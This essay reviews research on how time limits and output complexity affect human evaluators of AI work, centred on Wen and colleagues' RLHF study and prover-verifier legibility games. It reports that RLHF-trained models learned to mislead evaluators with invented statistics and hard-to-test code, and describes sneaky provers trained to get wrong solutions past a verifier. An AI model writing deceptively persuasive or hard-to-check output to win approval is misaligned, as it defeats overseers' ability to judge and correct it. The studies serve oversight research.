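# How time, tools and output length affect the accuracy of people who check AI work

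## Accuracy, time and the cost of a correct judgment

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, called evaluators or raters, to judge what the systems produce. Evaluators read an answer, a program or a proof and decide whether it is correct, or which of two answers is better. Some are contractors paid per judgment, some are specialists such as programmers or mathematicians, and some are members of the public who compare chatbots without pay. Their judgments help to train and rank AI models, and increasingly to decide whether people should believe research written by an AI system.

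A wrong judgment has the widest effect when it is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a batch of outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers use a reward model because human ratings cost too much to collect at every round. If raters tend to accept wrong answers written in confident prose, the reward model learns to score such answers highly and the language model learns to write them. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), developers often use either RLHF or a variant in which other AI systems supply the feedback.

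Poor ratings could also make later ratings worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible loop in which tired or passive overseers approve too much, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs discourage careful checking.

Rankings of AI models rest on even quicker judgments. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a question and pick the better of two models' answers. Companies use the resulting scores to evaluate, train and advertise their products. Wen and colleagues point out that such crowdsourced ratings often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on each.

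Research is the newest of the three uses, and it has too few experts to check the work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that human expert review is still essential where no reliable automatic test exists, and that AI systems can now produce candidate solutions faster than experts can read them. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) recount how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts while mathematicians were still digesting a long one it had released a month earlier on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Software can check that a proof follows from a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the intended problem.

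### Gold labels and the two error rates

A researcher scores an evaluator by comparing the evaluator's verdict with the gold label, the answer the researcher treats as true. The table contains 100 invented judgments.

| Gold label | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Output is wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The error rate is the share of all judgments that disagree with the gold label, here 9 + 14 out of 100, or 23%. Accuracy is the remaining 77%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepted, here 14 out of 40, or 35%. Researchers also score AI evaluators this way, as in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026).

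Evaluators with the same error rate can have different false positive rates. A cautious evaluator who rejected all 40 wrong outputs and 23 of the correct ones would also have an error rate of 23%, but a false positive rate of zero. This difference matters for RLHF because training rewards the wrong outputs that evaluators accept. Someone who accepted every output in this table without reading it would be 60% accurate, so a reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the outputs were correct.

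Gold labels usually come from human work. Wen and colleagues describe the ideal standard of correctness as the verdict of expert evaluators with no time limit, often several working together, and call it "too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation". A study that finds evaluators wrong by such a label therefore assumes that some people can get the answer right with enough time. The study's own evaluators might not have done so even with more time, because they may know less than the experts. They may also face a harder task if they are reading a fluent argument for the wrong answer, which someone working out the answer from scratch would not see.

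### Lost ability or rising price

Evaluators make more mistakes when outputs get more complex or more persuasive. In the best-known result, from Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often after the model was trained with RLHF, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs. These mistakes can be interpreted in two ways.

One interpretation is that evaluators have lost the ability to tell good work from bad because the outputs have become too hard for them to judge, even if the evaluators themselves have not changed. Wen and colleagues describe their finding this way, writing that RLHF "weakens humans' ability to evaluate". Their evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

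One interpretation is that correct judgments take more and more time, so the same evaluators could still reach the right verdict if they had longer than anyone has given them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) similarly describes a gap between what AI agents can do and what people can "afford to verify".

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are or that do too much to watch. For a decade, researchers in the field have considered both the limited supply of oversight and the limited ability of overseers, without always separating them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the field. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, which is a problem of supply. In 2022,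 Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs, which sounds much more like a problem of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers both, describing supervision that may be scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised.

Celik and Al-Hashimi come closer to separating them. They distinguish the delay between fast generation and slow expert evaluation from a "cognitive gap", where evaluation takes more effort than the available expertise, attention and capacity allow. Attention arguably also affects how long evaluation takes, so the two problems overlap somewhat. Celik and Al-Hashimi also note that checking the same claim might take a specialist a few minutes and a beginner several days, while someone trained in another field may be unable to check it at all. Whether a judgment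 is quick, slow or impossible therefore depends on both the output and the evaluator.

A result about AdaBoost, a standard machine-learning algorithm, appears to be a case where people could check AI work correctly but needed a lot of time to do it. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports an AI-assisted solution to an open question about whether the algorithm can fail to settle down. The researchers ended up with a certified result, but reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the models, mainly because the models' presentation had gaps and ambiguities. These made the argument less legible, meaning harder for a reader to check for errors. The checking may also have to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each new reader who wants to verify an argument has to reconstruct it.

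The two readings call for different remedies. If evaluators can still judge correctly but need longer to do it, a developer can allow more time per output, have them judge fewer outputs more carefully, or have the model write in a way that is quicker to check. If evaluators can no longer judge correctly, more time will barely help, and the developer needs different evaluators, help that supplies the knowledge they lack, or a way of checking that doesn't rely on their judgment. Some remedies might work in both cases. An AI assistant that points out a suspicious line may save a competent programmer ten minutes and may show a weaker one an error they would never have found. But a developer who picks the wrong reading can waste a lot of money, or give up on human judgment while it still works.

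### The time–accuracy curve

Both readings can be written as statements about one curve. Take a yes/no judgment, where guessing gives 50%, and let a(t) be the chance that an evaluator is right after t minutes on an output. A simple form for this time–accuracy curve is

a(t) = c − (c − 0.5) · exp(−t/τ)

Here c is the ceiling accuracy, which the evaluator would reach with unlimited time, and τ (tau, in minutes) measures how slowly accuracy rises with checking time. At t = 0 the exponential equals 1 and accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Accuracy has covered 63% of the distance from 0.5 to c after τ minutes, 86% after 2τ and 95% after 3τ. An evaluator who has lost the ability to judge the work has a low c, while one who can still judge it but needs more time has a high c and a long τ.

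Turning the formula round gives the cost of a correct judgment, the time needed to reach a stated accuracy p:

t = τ · ln((c − 0.5)/(c − p))

This has a solution only if p is below the ceiling c, since no amount of time is enough to reach c or higher. The time needed grows without limit as p approaches c, so the last few points of accuracy take the longest to gain.

The curve comes from psychology, where researchers have studied the trade-off between speed and accuracy for more than a century. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its first demonstration in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that accuracy varied systematically with the time they took. The usual explanation came later, from wartime statistics. It holds that a person takes in evidence gradually and answers once it favours one option by a large enough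 margin. Someone in a hurry accepts a smaller margin, so they answer sooner but make more mistakes, because random noise in the evidence has had less chance to average out.

Baek and Park (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, give the equation for a two-choice task and credit it to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren (1977). Their equation is the formula above with one more quantity, a delay at the start during which the person can only guess.

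*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* describes an experiment in which 21 people judged which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting. They were right 86.8% of the time with no deadline and 77.8% of the time under a heavy penalty for taking longer than 1.4 seconds. The people and the difficulty of the dots were the same in both conditions, so the deadline alone accounts for the nine-point gap.

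The other experiment, which Heitz ran with a colleague, compared people with high and low working memory on a task where they had to name a central letter and ignore the letters around it. The researchers set deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder trials, both groups began near chance and levelled off at about the same accuracy, but the low-memory group's accuracy rose more slowly as the deadlines got longer. Heitz says averages from a single setting offer "only a snapshot". Here, a single deadline in the middle of the range would have shown the low-memory group doing worse, but not why.

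### Three outputs and a three-minute limit

The same problem arises with AI outputs, but over longer times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator judges three kinds of output. Output A has a ceiling of 95% and a τ of 5 minutes. Output B has the same ceiling but a τ of 20 minutes, perhaps because it is a longer program with no helpful structure. Output C has a τ of 5 minutes but a ceiling of 64%, because most of its errors are of a kind this evaluator doesn't recognise.

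| Output | Ceiling c | τ | After 3 min | After 12 min | After 60 min | Time to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5 min | 70% | 91% | 95% | 7.5 min |
| B | 95% | 20 min | 56% | 70% | 93% | 30 min |
| C | 64% | 5 min | 56% | 63% | 64% | never |

A study with a three-minute limit might find that accuracy falls from 70% on an older model's outputs to 56% on a newer model's. The older outputs would be like A, but the newer ones could be like either B or C. The result wouldn't show which, because accuracy at three minutes is 56.27% on B and 56.32% on C. To detect a difference that small at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, a researcher would need roughly 16 million judgments of each. At twelve minutes, about 600 of each would be enough.

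If the newer outputs are like B, people can still judge them with 85% accuracy, but they need 30 minutes per output instead of 7.5. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, that raises the cost of each judgment from $7.50 to $30. If the outputs are like C, a developer who pays for 30 minutes of checking per output will spend ten times as much as before and raise accuracy only from 56% to 64%. A developer who mistakes B for C may conclude that people can no longer judge the work and replace them with an automatic check, when giving them 30 minutes per output would have been enough.

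Under this formula, accuracy at first rises at a rate of (c − 0.5)/τ per minute, so a study with a short time limit measures roughly that ratio. A low ceiling and slow checking both make the ratio small. To tell them apart, researchers have to give people enough time for the gains in accuracy to slow. That time depends on τ, which nobody knows before running the study.

### What the curve leaves out

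If we think of checking as a search for errors, we get the same curve, and the ceiling has a more concrete meaning. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker's checking of an AI draft with a law from search theory that Bernard Koopman set out in 1946. If a defect is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect.

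Suppose half the outputs are wrong, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm and accepts every output in which they find no error. Their accuracy is then 1 − 0.5 · exp(−t/κ), which is the time–accuracy curve with τ = κ and a ceiling of 100%. The search law therefore assumes that higher accuracy takes more time but is always within reach, because a patient enough checker finds every defect. A lower ceiling requires some errors that the evaluator would never find, however long they looked. If these make up a share h of all errors, the ceiling is 1 − h/2, which puts h at 10% for outputs A and B and 72% for C. On these assumptions, the evaluator accepts about 87% of the wrong outputs of either type B or type C after three minutes. After an hour, they accept 14% of the wrong Bs and still 72% of the wrong Cs.

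The search law and the smooth exponential are both convenient simplifications. Lijo tried detection curves of other shapes and found that some of the model's results, such as the rule tying the best checking time to the logarithm of the error rate, no longer held. Psychologists simplify too. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fits judgments of moving dots with a curve whose top is fixed at 100%. That may be reasonable for dots, but for AI-written proofs it would assume that people given enough time always judge correctly, which is the point in question. Wickelgren's general equation, as *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives it, describes d′, a measure of how well a person separates two kinds of thing whatever their leaning towards yes or no. Percent correct also depends on that leaning, so an evaluator who grows more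 trusting can lose accuracy without getting any worse at telling correct work from incorrect work.

A larger worry is that accuracy on dots levels off within a second or two, while accuracy in checking a proof or a program may not follow the same curve. It probably rises in jumps. An evaluator may learn little for forty minutes, then run the program on the right input and know the answer. A researcher who stopped measuring at thirty minutes would see a flat curve and could not tell it from a low ceiling on accuracy.

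More time can also make a judgment worse. If an output argues well for a wrong answer, an evaluator who starts out guessing may be persuaded by reading more of it. In the formula, the ceiling is then below 0.5, and accuracy falls towards it over time. In one condition that Wen and colleagues tested, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

If "unlimited" time is taken literally, a novice could take a degree in the subject and come back to the output, so nearly every evaluator would have a high ceiling. What the lost-ability reading treats as lost ability would then be a need for much more time. For practical purposes, the ceiling has to mean the level at which an evaluator's accuracy, with roughly the knowledge they already have, stops rising over the hours that someone might conceivably pay for. A researcher can estimate that level, provided at least one of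 the study's time limits is several times as long as τ.

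## Experiments that fix the time limit and change the output

In two of the best-known experiments on how well people judge AI work, researchers kept the time limit fixed, changed how they trained the model that wrote the outputs, and counted how often evaluators disagreed with the gold label. As with outputs B and C above, a fall in accuracy at a single time limit could come from a lower ceiling or from slower checking. Both experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often people misjudge today's models.

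### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it better at its task, using two tasks with known answers. One was reading comprehension on QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). Each question originally had four possible answers, and three to five people with no time limit had determined which was right. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one of the two and argue for it.

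In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

The researchers began with two open models of 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They trained each model to imitate good examples to produce its "before" version, then trained the models further against a reward to produce the "after" versions.

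The researchers tried three rewards. For the passages, they trained one reward model on human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, made with no time limit, and a more general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so to imitate this the researchers instead rewarded every program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts. The correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63, and the correlation between true correctness and human verdicts was only 0.49.

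The researchers hired 45 freelancers to judge the arguments and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. Each person made ten practice judgments, and the researchers then dismissed those who did badly, agreed with everything, were careless or seemed to be submitting a chatbot's answers. That left 35 people to judge arguments and 10 to judge programs. They were probably more careful than a typical crowd of raters.

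The researchers drew 250 questions from each dataset and had people judge both models' outputs. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had written an output. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. Programmers had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program. Everyone rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

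Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for being right with full confidence and $4 for being right with 75% confidence. They earned $2 for answering "unsure" or for being wrong with 75% confidence, and $1 for being wrong with full confidence. A programmer who had no idea after ten minutes would therefore earn an average of $5 by making a coin-flip guess with full confidence and $3 by making one with 75% confidence, compared with $2 for answering "unsure".

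### More wrong outputs accepted

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators made more mistakes after all three kinds of training.

| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
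| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they compare people's reactions to two wrong outputs for the same question. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs, so the increase didn't come from just a few people. The 90% figure comes from only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual cut-off for significance.

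The published figures allow a rough check on whether evaluators had simply become more trusting. Approval of the outputs rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 on programs. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the extra wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, as a share of all outputs, come to

(rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

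and the extra correct outputs that they rejected come to

(rise in error rate − rise in approval) / 2.

On programs, evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong outputs in every 100 and rejected almost as many correct ones as before. With the general reward model, they accepted 8.4 more wrong answers and rejected 1.0 fewer correct ones. With the task-specific one, they accepted 10.8 more wrong answers and rejected 4.8 more correct ones. A change of two points in the models' correctness would shift these estimates by only one point. The evaluators got worse at telling right from wrong, at least within the time they had. If they had only become more trusting, they would have accepted more of the correct outputs too, and they mostly didn't.

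RLHF changed the wrong outputs in ways that defeated quick checks. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

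The programs changed in a similar way. Evaluators often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines. Its code was also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied on tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

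Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. The models got more answers right, and false positives rose much less than they had under the flawed rewards. They concluded that the flawed rewards had taught the models to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

### Equal effort and unequal cost

Reduced effort doesn't explain the evaluators' extra mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later version's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety among them.

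These times don't rule out that people needed longer to judge correctly after RLHF, though, because the time limit capped what could be recorded. If a reader needed five minutes to see what was wrong with a typical argument before RLHF and forty minutes afterwards, the researchers would have recorded three minutes in both cases. On programs, the average was already 90% of the ten-minute limit before RLHF and 93% after, so it could not have risen much.

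The limit was especially tight for the passages. An adult reading at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute would need 16 minutes to read the average passage. In three minutes, an evaluator could read about a fifth of it or search it for a few phrases from the model's argument. Error rates were above 40% even before RLHF, which suggests that many evaluators were close to guessing.

Under the time–accuracy curve, either explanation can reproduce the results on programs exactly. If the ceiling stayed at 95% and only the speed of checking changed, accuracy of 68.7% after 540 seconds gives a τ of about 17 minutes, and 54.3% after 558 seconds gives a τ of about 93 minutes. The time needed to reach 85% accuracy would have risen from 25 minutes to nearly two hours and twenty minutes. If τ stayed at 5 minutes and only the ceiling changed, the ceiling would have fallen from 72% to 55%, and no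 amount of time would be enough to reach 85%. These are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true ceiling or τ. But an hour with each of the later programs would have clearly distinguished the two explanations, with 71% accuracy under the first and 55% under the second.

The incentives make the results on programs harder to interpret. After RLHF, evaluators accepted more wrong programs, and most of the increase was at 75% confidence rather than 100%. On average, a guess at 75% paid more than answering "unsure" but less than a guess at 100%. Some of the additional false positives may therefore have come from evaluators who weren't convinced a program was correct but had run out of time without seeing a test fail.

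### Who produced the gold labels

People without a time limit produced the gold labels for the passages, but they did so before the misleading arguments existed. The labels therefore show only that people with enough time can find the right option when no model is arguing for a wrong one. They don't prove that the evaluators could have judged correctly with more time. An evaluator who has just read a confident case for the wrong option might use extra time to check its quotations and change their mind, or to search the passage for support for what they now believe. We can't determine from the labels which is more likely.

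The case that checking takes more time is stronger for programs. The dataset's tests catch a wrong program however persuasive its code looks, and people wrote those tests without a time limit. Someone who wrote thirty varied tests would probably have caught the program that passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, even without understanding its code. The experiment didn't measure whether these ten students could have written good enough tests, or how long that would have taken them.

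### The dispute over the training setup

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may have come from training bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment and noticed that their retrained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length, because the training code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument but none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for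 sounding right but had no way to check whether it was. For the programming tasks, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three setups, passages with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with around 50% throughout the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original model couldn't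 learn to answer correctly, but the pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts, and they didn't test which.

Their evidence is limited because they didn't rerun the human study, the task-specific reward model or the programming task. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on programs. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they question how strongly that incentive acts in ordinary RLHF and whether this experiment can show that.

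Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed rewards to see what happens when supervision is poor. They never prompted or rewarded a model for deceiving the people who later judged it. They said that common training software also cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have the same problem. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a human rater who has no time to check a long article.

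This last defence is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, but the reward model had nothing to search. The defence also assumes that lack of time caused the bad training signal, which fits the view that correct judgments take a lot of time better than the view that people can no longer make them.

The critique concerns how the misleading outputs were produced, so the evaluators' verdicts on them and the rise in error rates still stand. A model that has seen a tenth of a passage has to invent much of its evidence, and an evaluator with enough time can expose an invented quotation by searching for it. A model that has read the whole passage could build its case from real quotations taken out of context, which an evaluator might miss even with more time. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how often RLHF produces misleading outputs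 while also making them easier to expose than a better model's would be.

Evidence from a different setup also suggests that RLHF can encourage misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF and reports that the share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. On a set of politically sensitive questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures measure evaluator satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language, not how often a person with a fixed amount of time could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

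### Forty-five seconds for a maths solution

Outputs can also become harder to judge when nobody trains the model to please people. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a baseline model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model got many more problems right, but its written solutions became longer and began to include several ways of solving the same problem. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in correct answers.

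The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the starting model, from two later points in this training, and from a different kind of training meant to keep solutions readable. Each contractor had 45 seconds per solution and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. They couldn't use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The researchers limited each person to four hours of work to reduce learning and fatigue, and left out four people whose verdicts were no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments in total.

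In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. On solutions from the model trained only for correctness, they made nearly twice as many errors and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where checking matters most.

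The longer times are useful evidence that people need more time even when they judge correctly. Wen's experiment couldn't show this because its readers used all their time from the start. The 45-second limit still cut off the slowest judgments, so the true increase may be larger. Some contractors may also never have worked out what the strangest solutions meant, however long they had.

It's very unlikely, however, that the contractors had lost the ability to judge these problems. The questions involved things like the combined weight of several animals in a container. With ten minutes and a sheet of paper, most adults could ignore the model's solution, work out the answer themselves and compare it with the model's. Their ceiling accuracy on the final answer should therefore be high, however badly the solution is written. This works only when the evaluator can solve the problem alone, so the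 same reasoning doesn't apply to a research proof or a large program.

Part of the measured loss may also come from how the researchers defined a correct solution. Their automatic grader checked only the final answer, but they told contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected a muddled argument with the right final answer would presumably have been marked wrong.

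The result seems to conflict with Wen's finding that training on true correctness led to far fewer misleading outputs. The experiments differ in many ways, including the models and the tasks. One likely reason for the conflict is that a maths solution contains the model's working, so training the model to get the right answer can also change the text people have to read. In Wen's reading task, the model had to pick an answer and then defend it, and training on correctness did little to change the explanations.

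### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues tried to restore legibility by training a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It stood in for a person who knows less than the model or has less time. The training went through several rounds:

1. The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
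2. They collected solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, and trained the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
3. They trained the prover in two roles, which they assigned at random through its instructions. In the "helpful" role, they rewarded correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, they rewarded incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
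4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material, reset both models to their starting weights and began the next round.

The reward in the third step depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the other solutions to the same problem. If V′ was zero or below, the prover received −1. If V′ was positive, it received V′ when the solution suited its role and −V′ when it didn't, so a helpful prover lost V′ for a wrong solution that scored above average.

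When a trick fooled the verifier in one round, the verifier was trained on it in the next, so the sneaky prover had to find a new one. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones were sound except for one small error, such as a misreading of the question. The helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could still tell apart from these incorrect ones as their errors became subtler.

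Kirchner and colleagues called a system perfectly legible if the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions, while no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. They proved that in an idealised version of the game, where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can, a stable outcome exists exactly when the system is perfectly legible. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which real language models can't be, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

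The method depended on several details. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training was unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. In a version that put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different writing styles. The researchers suspected that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths.

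With the better-performing reward, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. On the time–accuracy curve, correct judgments took less time after the training, at least within 45 seconds.

According to OpenAI, the method achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of performance the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with the method and 80% with training for correctness alone.

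The legible model's lower accuracy can cancel out much of the benefit. Out of 100 solutions, the more accurate model would write 20 wrong ones and the more legible model 40. Evaluators would accept fewer wrong answers from the legible model only if their false positive rate on its solutions were less than half as high. The reported difference in errors is close to a factor of two, but it includes correct solutions that contractors rejected, so we can't tell which model would get fewer wrong answers past evaluators. A developer who needs to know which answers to trust, such as one collecting ratings for training, might still prefer the legible model.

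The same training produced the sneaky prover, a model that writes wrong solutions which are hard to catch. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors with one minute per solution became less accurate on its outputs over successive rounds. The researchers warn that this pilot may be flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired during that time.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

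Kirchner and colleagues suspected the tax might be avoidable. In their setup, the prover used the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier, so pressure to be readable may have restricted its reasoning. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working in a form that a weaker verifier could check. In the translator's faithful role, the researchers penalised it for changing the solver's answer. They rewarded convincing rewrites when the solver was right and penalised them when the solver was wrong. In its sneaky role, the translator received the true answer and was rewarded for arguing convincingly for a different one. The verifier learned to separate correct solutions from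 incorrect ones written in either role.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained with a method like that of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. However, the comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Kim and Lee note that their single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to legibility. Their solver and translator were also built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so this 2026 work doesn't show how the method would perform with a strong model.

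Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge, only observing that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured over successive rounds. About 43% still ended in a wrong answer, and a tidy layout could make the mistakes in those solutions easier to find or make the solutions look correct. In Wen's experiment, more consistent arguments for wrong answers led more people to accept them. The translator's training is meant to prevent this by penalising convincing rewrites of wrong answers, but it relies on a small verifier to identify them, and a person with 45 seconds may notice different things.

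## Experiments that change the time allowed

An experiment with a single time limit can't show whether people with low accuracy would have done better with more time. Giving people different amounts of time on the same material at least lets researchers see whether accuracy is still rising when time runs out. Only a handful of researchers have done this, and in most of their experiments people answered questions or looked at pictures instead of checking a model's reasoning.

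### Forty-five seconds or no limit

The reading questions that Wen and colleagues used come from *QuALITY*, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to write questions with four possible answers about long stories and articles. They also recruited 45 crowd workers who had passed a reading test, and compared the answers of hurried and unhurried readers.

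In the timed version, readers could study the question and the four options for as long as they liked before opening the passage. They then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. In the untimed version, they read a whole passage and answered all 20 of its questions, which took about 50 to 60 minutes.

Readers given 45 seconds were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Untimed readers were right 91.2% of the time, but that figure is probably a little too high, because their own answers counted towards the gold label. Pang and colleagues therefore gave a sample of 367 questions to new readers, three per question, whose answers didn't count towards it. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the harder half of the dataset, which consists of the questions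 that most timed readers got wrong. People who failed these questions in 45 seconds would mostly have succeeded with more time.

The accuracy gap between timed and untimed readers is wider than it would be for ordinary questions. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each clear question that most timed readers got wrong, which encouraged them to write questions that are hard to answer by skimming. The researchers also dropped questions that most untimed readers found ambiguous and replaced the answers of untimed readers whose accuracy fell below 75%.

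Using more readers did not make up for giving each one less time. Five people answered each timed question, and the majority was right on only half of the final set. Based on workers' average pay, five timed answers cost about $1.64 and one untimed answer about 73 cents. The writers' bonuses exaggerate the benefit of extra time here too, but a developer who takes the majority of several quick ratings may be paying more for a less accurate answer.

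Untimed readers spent two and a half to three minutes per question, close to the three-minute limit in Wen's experiment. They could do this because they read each passage once and then answered 20 questions about it. At a typical reading speed, reading the passage took about 16 of their 50 to 60 minutes. Someone with a single question would still need those 16 minutes, so a careful answer would take roughly 18 minutes instead of three. The time needed for a correct judgment therefore depends on how many questions the reader answers about the same passage.

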